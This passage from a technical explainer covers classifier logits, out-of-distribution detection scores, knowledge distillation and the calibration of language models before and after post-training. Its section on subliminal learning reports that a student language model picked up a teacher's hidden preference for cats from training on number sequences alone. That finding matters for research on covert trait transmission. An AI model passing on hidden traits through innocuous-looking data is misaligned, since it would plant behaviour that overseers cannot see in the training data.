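
where the vector $v_k$ and the number $a_k$ are constant.

According to the theorem, multiplying almost any input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$ makes the confidence tend to 1, provided that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

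The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't come back to it. As there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. From then on, the gap between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$z_i(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j).$$

The logit of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ therefore increases its lead over every other logit at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows, except on the negligible set of inputs where two classes tie. If the lead over each of nine other classes grows by 0.5 whenever $\alpha$ rises by 1, and the constants are equal, the confidence is 23 percent at $\alpha = 2$, 94 percent at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96 percent at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling can't prevent this rise in confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the rate at which the lead grows, so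 the same confidences appear at twice the value of $\alpha$.

The proof covers networks with convolutional, fully connected and residual layers, but not vision transformers, which aren't piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues proved that the result doesn't hold for a radial basis network, which gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data, where its units' outputs are close to zero.

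The theorem has little direct bearing on realistic images, because pixel values have a fixed range and $\alpha$ can't grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point this out, and tested how much the limit matters. They multiplied images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. After they forced the pixel values back into the allowed range, the network's confidence was still above 95 percent on nearly all the images. Images that a camera could in principle record can therefore produce the effect, although these images look like harsh static rather than photographs.

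The effect was milder on real photographs. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network and of a second network that Hein and colleagues additionally trained to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible.

| Images | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
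| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |

The extra training reduced confidence on noise to the minimum possible with ten classes and greatly reduced it on house numbers, without lowering accuracy. It did not reduce confidence on unfamiliar objects and classrooms. A network can therefore have suitably low confidence far from its training data and still be overconfident on ordinary photographs of things it was not trained on.

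### Ranking unfamiliar images by softmax confidence

Confidence on unfamiliar images is usually too high, but it still tends to be lower than on familiar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using this difference to flag any input whose softmax confidence is below a chosen threshold, and this became the standard baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, instead of correct predictions from mistakes.

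| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 0.91 |

A confidence of 91 percent is useless as a probability when the image contains no digit. But the network usually gave real digits even higher confidence, so ranking images by confidence still tended to put real digits first. The baseline nearly failed when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC on words from blogs was only 0.61.

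### The maximum-logit and energy scores

Softmax ignores the offset, so the logits 10, 5, 5 and the logits 2, −3, −3 both give probabilities of 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. But if familiar images tend to produce large logits and unfamiliar ones small logits, that difference of 8 is useful. Two scores keep it. The maximum-logit score is the top logit, $z_{\text{top}}$, and the energy score is

$$L = \log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right).$$

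In the example the maximum logits are 10 and 2, and the energy scores are 10.01 and 2.01. The energy score is always at least as large as the maximum logit, and exceeds it by at most $\log K$.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the maximum logit for classifiers with many similar classes. Suppose a photograph of a husky produces logits of 12 for "husky", 11.8 for "wolf" and 2 for "lorry", while a photograph of a teapot, which belongs to none of these classes, produces 4, 1 and 1. The confidence is 0.55 for the husky and 0.91 for the teapot, so the baseline would flag the husky by mistake. The maximum logit is 12 for the husky and only 4 for the teapot, so using it would flag the teapot instead.

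The results mostly support this reasoning. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are quite distinct, the maximum logit raised the AUROC only from 0.901 to 0.902. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.87 on pictures of textures and from 0.79 to 0.83 on photographs of places, but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on one kind of noise. For a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, the average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of 69 other kinds of place, the most realistic of the five tests, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64.

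*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score for this purpose. It defines energy as $-L$, so low energy means familiar. The logarithm of the softmax confidence is $z_{\text{top}} - L$. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 network had a confidence of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a house number, while $L$ was 11.19 and 7.11. This example is weaker evidence for the energy score than the wider gap suggests, because confidence also ranked the familiar image higher, and a detector only needs the right order.

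The averages over six sets of unfamiliar images are better evidence. Liu, Owens and colleagues chose thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. On average, 51.0 percent passed with softmax confidence and 33.0 percent with the energy score. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the energy score still let through 73.6 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for softmax confidence.

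### Open-set recognition

Many of those tests pair photographs with noise, textures or house numbers, which differ from the training images in style as well as subject. Open-set recognition is a narrower task, in which a network learns some of the classes in a dataset and then must identify images from the remaining classes as new.

Vaze and colleagues found that the maximum logit beat softmax confidence on all six standard tests when both used the same network. The AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.936 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.827 to 0.830 on TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet. Better training helped far more. Longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on TinyImageNet to 0.827, from the 0.577 reported in earlier work. Across datasets and methods, the correlation between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting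 new ones was 0.95.

One explanation for the maximum logit's advantage lies in the network's last layer, which computes each logit as $w_k \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a vector of features extracted from the image and $w_k$ is a vector of weights for class $k$. During training, the feature vectors of images from known classes grew much longer than those of images from unknown classes. A longer feature vector lowers the loss on a correctly classified image but raises it on a misclassified one, so training keeps the vectors of difficult images short. Images of new classes apparently get short vectors because the network processes them like difficult images.

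New classes that closely resemble known ones remained hard to detect. Vaze and colleagues sorted unused ImageNet categories by their distance from the 1,000 known ones in ImageNet's tree of categories. Scoring images by their maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.787 for the distant categories and 0.728 for the close ones. For bird species, the AUROC was 0.883 when the new species shared few visible traits with the known ones and 0.793 when they shared many.

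### What the training loss leaves open

Liu, Owens and colleagues also claim that the energy score has a theoretical basis, because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. The idea comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019). *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* reinterprets a classifier as a joint model of images and labels. If $e^{z_y}$ is proportional to the joint probability of image $x$ and label $y$, then the sum of $e^{z_y}$ over the labels is proportional to $p(x)$, and the logarithm of that sum is the energy score.

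But cross-entropy doesn't require $e^{z_y}$ to be proportional to that probability. Adding any function $c(x)$ of the image to all its logits leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged, but multiplies the image's implied density by $e^{c(x)}$. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves both facts. Two networks with the same loss can therefore rank images by energy score in opposite orders. Grathwohl and colleagues obtained better detection by training on the joint distribution, which does constrain the density. For a network trained only on cross-entropy, the energy score's usefulness is an empirical by-product of training.

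The by-product may come from how training updates the last layer. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class, and these slopes add up to zero. Each step of ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the last layer's weight vectors $w_k$ unchanged, and weight decay shrinks it. The weights start out random and nearly cancel, so the average logit should stay close to zero on every image. In such a network, the top logit is roughly the amount by which it exceeds the average, so it reflects the gaps between logits. The logits 10, 5, 5 and 2, −3, −3 have the same gaps but averages of 6.7 and −1.3, so one network would rarely produce both.

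If this is right, a detector should work without the offset, and ODIN, an older method, does. It slightly adjusts the image and then uses softmax confidence at a high temperature, which in effect ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average. In tests by Liu, Owens and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ODIN accepted 35.7 percent of unfamiliar images, close to the energy score's 33.0 percent. In *DAVIS* (2026), it accepted fewer than the energy score, 29.0 against 35.6 percent. The adjustment to the image may account for some of this, so these results don't isolate the effect of ignoring the offset, but they fit with the finding that the offset doesn't help calibration. The "raw size" that these scores use is probably mostly the size of the gaps to all the other classes, which ordinary softmax confidence reflects badly.

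The same calculation shows that the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to these scores too. If the gaps grow without limit while the average stays near zero, the top logit must also grow without limit, so an input very far from the training data will score as extremely familiar.

Training can also give a network's energy scores a fixed meaning. Liu, Owens and colleagues fine-tuned a network on a large collection of other images, penalizing it whenever a familiar image scored too low or an unfamiliar one too high. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 33.0 to 3.3 percent without hurting accuracy. An earlier method used the same extra images but pushed the softmax probabilities towards equality, and it reached 8.5 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on unfamiliar images, and a smaller part from using energy.

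### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use softmax confidence, the maximum logit and the energy score as baselines, for instance among the 15 detectors in *TriScore* (2026). None of the three is best for every network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) found that softmax confidence worked best for one version of ResNet, the maximum logit for a Swin Transformer and the energy score for MobileNetV3, a small network for phones.

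Newer detectors often beat all three on the older tests. In *DAVIS*, softmax confidence accepted 58.4 percent of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 and the energy score accepted 35.6 percent. SCALE, which first adjusts the network's internal signals, accepted 21.7 percent. Such gains may not carry over to other architectures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) supports earlier evidence that researchers have unintentionally tuned many detectors to the internal signals of convolutional networks. According to *CORE* (2026), scores based only on logits are the most consistent across architectures, while methods that measure distances between internal features are the least portable, as their performance drops most between convolutional networks and transformers.

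Logit scores are still weakest at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the energy score of an ImageNet ResNet had an AUROC of 0.91 on photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, but only 0.72 on the close categories selected by Vaze and colleagues, no better than their result with the maximum logit four years earlier. The paper's proposed replacement, which uses the gaps between the top logit and the others, had the best average result of the methods compared.

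*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is harder still. Its unfamiliar images come from ImageNet's own validation set, so they don't differ from the familiar ones in source or style. The study tested 21 detectors on eight networks trained with labels, again with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of familiar images. The best pairing of detector and network accepted 64.4 percent of the unfamiliar images, and the best detector for a ResNet accepted 80.2 percent. For six of the eight networks, the best detector measured how far an image's internal features lay from those typical of each class, but it beat the runner-up only narrowly, by 2.1 points for the ResNet.

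Better scores may not solve this problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty treat uncertainty about the class as unfamiliarity with the image. A photograph of a dog that could be a husky or a wolf is familiar but gives uncertain logits, while a breed that isn't one of the classes but looks just like a husky is unfamiliar and still gives confident logits. Detectors based on internal features make a similar mistake when they treat distance in feature space as unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on unfamiliar examples did not remove these errors. They also found that models that estimate $p(x)$ directly, as Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to do, have their own fundamental limitations.

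## Training one network on another's logits

Researchers can also find out what a network's logits contain by training a second network on them and testing what it learns. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher" network. Engineers mostly use distillation to get a small network that is nearly as accurate as a large one. But if the student learns something it couldn't have learned from its own images and labels, the teacher's outputs must have contained that information.

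Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the method its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that we can learn a lot about how a network generalises from the probabilities it gives to lower-ranked classes. A good classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. It might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse. Both images have the same label, and only the lower logits show which other digit each one resembles.

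### Softened targets

Probabilities this small barely affect the cross-entropy, so a student trained on them directly would learn almost nothing from them. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's logits by a high temperature before applying softmax, and train the student at the same temperature. This is the same operation as temperature scaling, but its purpose here is to make the small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training. At a temperature of 20, the teacher's probability that the first 2 is a 3 rises from a millionth of the top class's probability to 50 percent of it, and the probability that it is a 7 rises from a billionth to 35 percent. After training, the student uses a temperature of 1.

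At very high temperatures, this amounts to matching the logits directly. Let $v_i$ be the teacher's logits and $z_i$ the student's, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be their softened probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. When $T$ is large compared with the logits, $e^{z/T}$ is close to $1 + z/T$, and with $K$ classes the slope is approximately

$$\frac{1}{KT^2}\bigl[(z_i - \bar z) - (v_i - \bar v)\bigr],$$

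where $\bar z$ and $\bar v$ are the average logits on that image. The student is then minimising the squared difference between the two lists of logits, each measured from its own average. The teacher's offset drops out, so everything the student learns comes from the gaps.

A lower temperature gives less weight to logits far below the average. This can help, because the teacher's training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise. In experiments on handwritten digits, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two hidden layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best, so a very small student did better when it largely ignored the lowest logits.

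The teacher in these experiments made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's outputs at a temperature of 20. The teacher had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the smaller network learned some of what the teacher had learned from them without seeing any shifted images itself.

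### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test images, including 133 on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised 87 percent of the threes without having trained on any. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for the class 3 was too low. This bias is a constant that the last layer adds to the class's logit on every image. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the total fell to 109 errors, only 14 of them on threes, and the student recognised 98.6 percent of the threes.

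Choosing the value 3.5 using the test images makes the result look slightly better than it should, but a single constant can't describe the shape of a digit. The student must have learned that shape from how the teacher's logit for 3 varied across images of other digits. Adding a constant to one class's logit doesn't change how the images rank by that logit. The student had therefore learned which images look more like a 3, but not how high the logit had to be before "3" was the best answer. The same happened in a harsher test, where a student trained only on sevens and eights had an error rate of 47.3 percent. Lowering the biases for those two digits by 7.6 cut it to 13.2 percent.

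These experiments don't show whether the order of the lower-ranked classes would have been enough on its own, because the student also learned from the sizes of the gaps between logits.

The result doesn't carry over easily to photographs. In *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues (2024) removed five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a student's training images. With an ordinary teacher, the student never recognised those classes. On CIFAR-100, students recognised at most 2.7 percent of images from the missing classes. These students also trained on the true labels, which push a missing class's logit down on every image, so low biases may explain part of the failure.

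However, the results depended heavily on the teacher. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned some teachers so that their outputs varied more between images of the same class. This made the CIFAR-100 teacher slightly less accurate (75.2 instead of 75.6 percent), but its students recognised 22 to 33 percent of images from the missing classes. For one missing CIFAR-10 class, the share of images recognised rose from 0 to 84 percent.

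### Better calibrated teachers that teach less

Label smoothing has nearly the opposite effect on a teacher. It takes a share $\alpha$ of the target from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets has a gap of $\log 91$, about 4.5, between the correct class's logit and every other logit. The gaps are the same whether a 2 looks like a 3 or like a 7.

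In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found that label smoothing improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling in two of three tests, and somewhat less in the third. The table gives the ECE.

| Network and task | Neither | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 56 layers, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
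| Transformer, English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

But networks trained with label smoothing made worse teachers. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without it had an error rate of 0.67 percent, and its student 0.74 percent. A teacher trained with label smoothing was more accurate, with an error rate of 0.59 percent, but its student had an error rate of 0.91 percent.

Distillation resembles label smoothing because both replace an all-or-nothing target with a softer one, as *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) points out. Some of distillation's benefit could therefore come from the softer targets alone. Müller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. Students of teachers trained without label smoothing were more accurate than any student trained with label smoothing and no teacher, so the differences among the teacher's scores for the wrong classes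 also helped. Students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than students with no teacher, and sometimes did worse.

To measure how much information smoothing had erased, the researchers took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the gap between those two logits carries about which image the network is processing. This information would be $\log 600$, about 6.4, if every image had a distinctive gap, and $\log 2$, about 0.7, if the gap identified only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to only slightly above $\log 2$.

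Temperature scaling loses no information, because it divides every gap between logits by the same number, and multiplying by that number recovers the original gaps. ECE can't distinguish a temperature-scaled network from one trained with label smoothing. A network can therefore be well calibrated even if its lower logits carry little information about the image, or badly overconfident even if they carry a lot. The evidence for this is slightly indirect, since Müller and colleagues measured calibration on different networks from the ones they used as teachers.

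In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues disputed that label smoothing makes a network a worse teacher. They accepted that smoothing erases information, but argued that this matters mainly for classes that are easy to tell apart anyway, such as poodles and fish. For similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles, smoothing moves the network's internal representations further apart. In their experiments, students of smoothed teachers did at least as well as students of unsmoothed ones.

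In *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) traced much of the disagreement to temperature. The table shows the accuracy of their ImageNet students, all trained with a 50-layer ResNet as the teacher.

| Temperature | 18-layer student, ordinary teacher | 18-layer student, smoothed teacher | 50-layer student, ordinary teacher | 50-layer student, smoothed teacher |
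|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 71.3% | 68.4% | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 69.6% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 75.8% |

At a temperature of 1, smoothing did no harm. At higher temperatures it lowered the smaller student's score by about three points but made little difference to the larger one. Chandrasegaran and colleagues attribute the drop to similar classes keeping slightly higher probabilities than the rest after smoothing. A high temperature magnifies these until the student starts to confuse the similar classes. This explanation fits the digit experiment of Müller and colleagues, which matched logits directly and so corresponds to a very high temperature. It doesn't account for their CIFAR-10 result, for which they used smoothed teachers at a temperature of 1.

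Better-calibrated teachers tend to produce more accurate students. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained students on CIFAR-100 with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error, measured over all classes, accounted for 90 to 92 percent of the variation in student accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 56 to 68 percent. Dividing the teacher's logits by 1.5 usually improved the student. In one case this made the teacher underconfident and raised this error from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student still gained about one percentage point in accuracy. The benefit may therefore come from softer targets, and calibration may only correlate with them.

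### Random labels that leak through the logits

The gaps between the teacher's logits mostly describe resemblances between images in the examples so far, but they can also contain information about the teacher that has nothing to do with the image. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) assigned each of a set of random points in a plane one of three labels at random and trained a teacher to memorise them all. They then trained students on 60 percent of the points and tested them on the rest. Students trained on the labels got about 30 percent right, roughly the same as guessing. Students trained on the teacher's softened probabilities got about 50 percent right, although a point's position could not have predicted its label.

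A linear classifier with two classes shows how a student can learn a teacher's memorised labels from its logits on other examples. The teacher's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, $w \cdot x$. Suppose the teacher has 1,600 weights and has memorised random labels for 2,400 examples. Its logits for 1,600 of those examples give 1,600 equations for the 1,600 unknown weights. A student can solve them, recover $w$ exactly and reproduce the labels of the other 800 examples. The labels would give only the sign of each logit, which leaves many possible values of $w$.

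The exact sizes of the logits matter for this kind of leak. Behrens and Zdeborová found that the leak depended strongly on temperature. At low temperatures, the softened probabilities are close to ordinary labels, and the student learns little about the teacher.

### Learning digits from outputs that stand for nothing

In a 2025 paper on what they call subliminal learning, Alex Cloud and colleagues trained a student network without using the teacher's class logits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten logits for the ten digits and three extra ones that stand for no class. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the ten class logits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher did and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs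 on images of random noise. Its training uses no digit images, no labels and none of the teacher's class logits.

The students nevertheless classified an average of 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. The average agrees with the original result, which *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives as over 50 percent. The students matched softmax probabilities computed from the three extra logits, so again the offset had no effect, and all the information came from two gaps between logits per noise image.

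Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Its extra outputs on a noise image then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the slopes of those outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from the same weights, and takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, moves in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. Comparing this direction with the teacher's gives

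$$\Delta \cdot (J^{\top}J\Delta) = |J\Delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's is therefore never negative. If $\Delta$ was a single gradient step that lowered the loss on digits, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. The argument fails for a student with different initial weights because its $J$ is different.

The proof covers only the first step of training, and real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora found that the students' steps continued to favour digit classification, but only slightly. About 78 percent of the steps pointed in a helpful direction, and on average the steps were almost at right angles to the most helpful direction. When they removed the helpful part of each step, the students matched the extra outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent.

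Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student's initial weights matter in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. In their smaller network, students that started with the teacher's initial weights reached 75 percent accuracy, compared with 9.5 percent for students that started with different ones. Students also did better when they copied the teacher on images of noise than on real digits.

This is hard to reconcile with reading every logit as a belief about the input. The noise images contain no digits, and the extra outputs don't correspond to any class. If those outputs had described the images, a student with any initial weights could have learned from them. They instead reflect how training changed the teacher's weights, and in this experiment only a student with the same initial weights as the teacher could learn from them.

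The need for shared initial weights seems to be weaker for language models, where Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect. When Li, Ying and colleagues trained a model on number sequences from a teacher with a hidden preference for cats, it named the cat as its favourite animal in 91 percent of answers, up from 3 percent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that teacher and student must share their initial weights, unless training on similar data gives them the necessary common structures. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported that transfer between language models did not require shared initial weights, training text, size or architecture.

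In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had learned a task whose answers are sets of four numbers, and the students trained on its continuations of short word lists. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token had an average error of 3.73 on the number task, compared with the teacher's 1.05. A student that learned only from the tokens the teacher produced had an error of 5.88, worse than always guessing the average.

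## Language models answering multiple-choice questions

A language model predicts the next token, so it has a logit for every token in its vocabulary, whereas an image classifier has one per class. To use a language model as a classifier, researchers give it a question with options lettered A to D, end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the logits of the four letter tokens. They apply softmax to only those four, which gives the same result as dividing each letter's probability by the total for all four.

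Suppose the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.48, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04, and spreads the remaining 0.20 over other tokens. Renormalising over the four letters gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. It would give the same values if the letters kept these proportions but had a total probability of only 0.01, because the response would almost certainly begin with a word such as "Sure".

The result is the model's probability that the next token is "A", given that it is one of the four letters. This equals the probability that option A is correct only if the model predicts each letter according to how likely its option is to be correct. The model might instead assign a higher probability to a letter for reasons unrelated to the option beside it.

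### Preferences for particular letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three multiple-choice tests. They gave Meta's Llama-30B 1,000 questions from MMLU. The correct answer was A, B, C and D 250 times each, but the model chose A for 34.6 percent of the questions and D for 15.8 percent. The researchers also moved every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. The table shows how this changed accuracy.

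| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

A model that favours option A may prefer the letter itself or the first position in the list. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy remained about as uneven across letters. When they removed the letters and had it write out its chosen option, most of the unevenness on MMLU disappeared, so the letters were the main cause for this model. Telling it that the options had been shuffled did not reduce the unevenness. Some other models also favoured certain positions, with no regular pattern.

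Zheng and colleagues correct for the preference by assuming that a letter's probability is proportional to a prior for the letter multiplied by a probability for the option beside it. In terms of logits, each letter adds its own constant. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when A labels "Paris" and 0.6 when A labels "Lyon". The log-odds of A are $\log 4$ in the first case and $\log 1.5$ in the second. If $b$ is the letter's contribution and $c$ is the contribution of "Paris", then

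$$b + c = \log 4, \qquad b - c = \log 1.5,$$

so $b$ is about 0.90 and $c$ about 0.49. Without the letter preference, "Paris" has a probability of 0.62. In the second case, the model ranks "Lyon" first only because it is next to an A.

With four options, one can move each option through all four letters and average the logarithm of each letter's probability, without knowing the correct answers. Each letter has then labelled every option once, so the options contribute equally to the four averages, and any differences between the averages come from the letters. Zheng and colleagues estimate the constants on a small share of the questions, for example 5 percent, and reuse them for the rest. Temperature scaling couldn't make this correction because it never changes the class order, which is sometimes wrong here.

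### Answers with several wordings

Researchers can avoid letters by comparing the probabilities of the options' full text. But *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability. Suppose a model gives "computer" 0.30, "PC" 0.25 and "telephone" 0.35. If only "computer" and "telephone" are among the options, "telephone" wins, although "computer" and "PC" total 0.55. Holtzman and colleagues adjust for this by reweighting each option according to how likely its wording is in that kind of task when the model isn't shown the particular question.

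*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition under which competition between wordings of the same answer can't change the prediction. If text outside the listed options has less total probability than the gap between the top two options, adding all of it to the runner-up would still leave the runner-up behind. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and other text has 0.15, the runner-up could reach only 0.45. The first option's probability could still be wrong, since some of the 0.15 may belong to other wordings of either answer.

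This may be part of why earlier language models were poorly calibrated. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that models such as Google's T5 were poorly calibrated, and improved their calibration by phrasing each answer in several ways. Lettered options avoid the problem because each answer is a single token. Zheng and colleagues also found that removing the letters and comparing the options' text usually lowered accuracy, so lettered options are often the better choice despite the models' bias toward certain letters.

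### Good calibration before post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models, which were trained only to predict text and had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model was well calibrated on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, when the prompt listed lettered answer options. Calibration usually improved with model size, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Accuracy and calibration showed no noticeable correlation across the BIG Bench tasks, so the model could be well calibrated even on tasks it did badly on.

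Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, even after seeing 20 examples. With this option, a model must judge whether any of the listed answers is correct, instead of only comparing them with each other.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore also asked the model about one proposed answer at a time, with "True" and "False" as the lettered options. They called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). For answers taken from existing tests, P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident. For answers the model had written itself, P(True) was usually close to 50 percent and poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples. Even without examples, the order in which P(True) ranked these answers was informative, and adding examples improved calibration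 more than AUROC.

In 2023 OpenAI published calibration results for GPT-4 on part of MMLU. The model's expected calibration error was 0.7 percent before post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, and 7.4 percent afterwards. Post-trained GPT-4 could still be better calibrated than GPT-3.5. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, 93 percent of them were correct, compared with 55 percent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

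Post-training also worsens calibration in newer models. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of three models on a corrected version of MMLU. Post-training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 77.2 to 82.5 percent, but raised its ECE from 3.1 to 12.7 percent. Its Brier score also got slightly worse, so the gain in accuracy didn't make up for the worse probabilities. The ECE of the other two models rose from 2.1 to 25.3 percent and from 5.3 to 16.6 percent.

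### Why rewards can widen the gaps

A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. Suppose it gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on each of a group of questions but is right on only 60 percent of them. Lowering that probability to 0.6 and raising the others in proportion increases the loss by 0.154 when the top answer is right and reduces it by 0.288 when it is wrong, so the average loss falls by about 0.02. If the model can easily learn this adjustment, training should already have made it.

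Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people, or an automatic check, judge to be good. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, and that A is correct with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A model that answers A with probability $q$ has an expected reward of

$$0.6q + 0.4(1 - q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best policy is always to answer A, and it would be the same if A were correct with probability 0.51 or 0.99. As with the hinge loss, the ideal output shows which answer is more likely but not by how much. Real post-training usually stops well short of this extreme, so the letter probabilities keep some of their earlier information.

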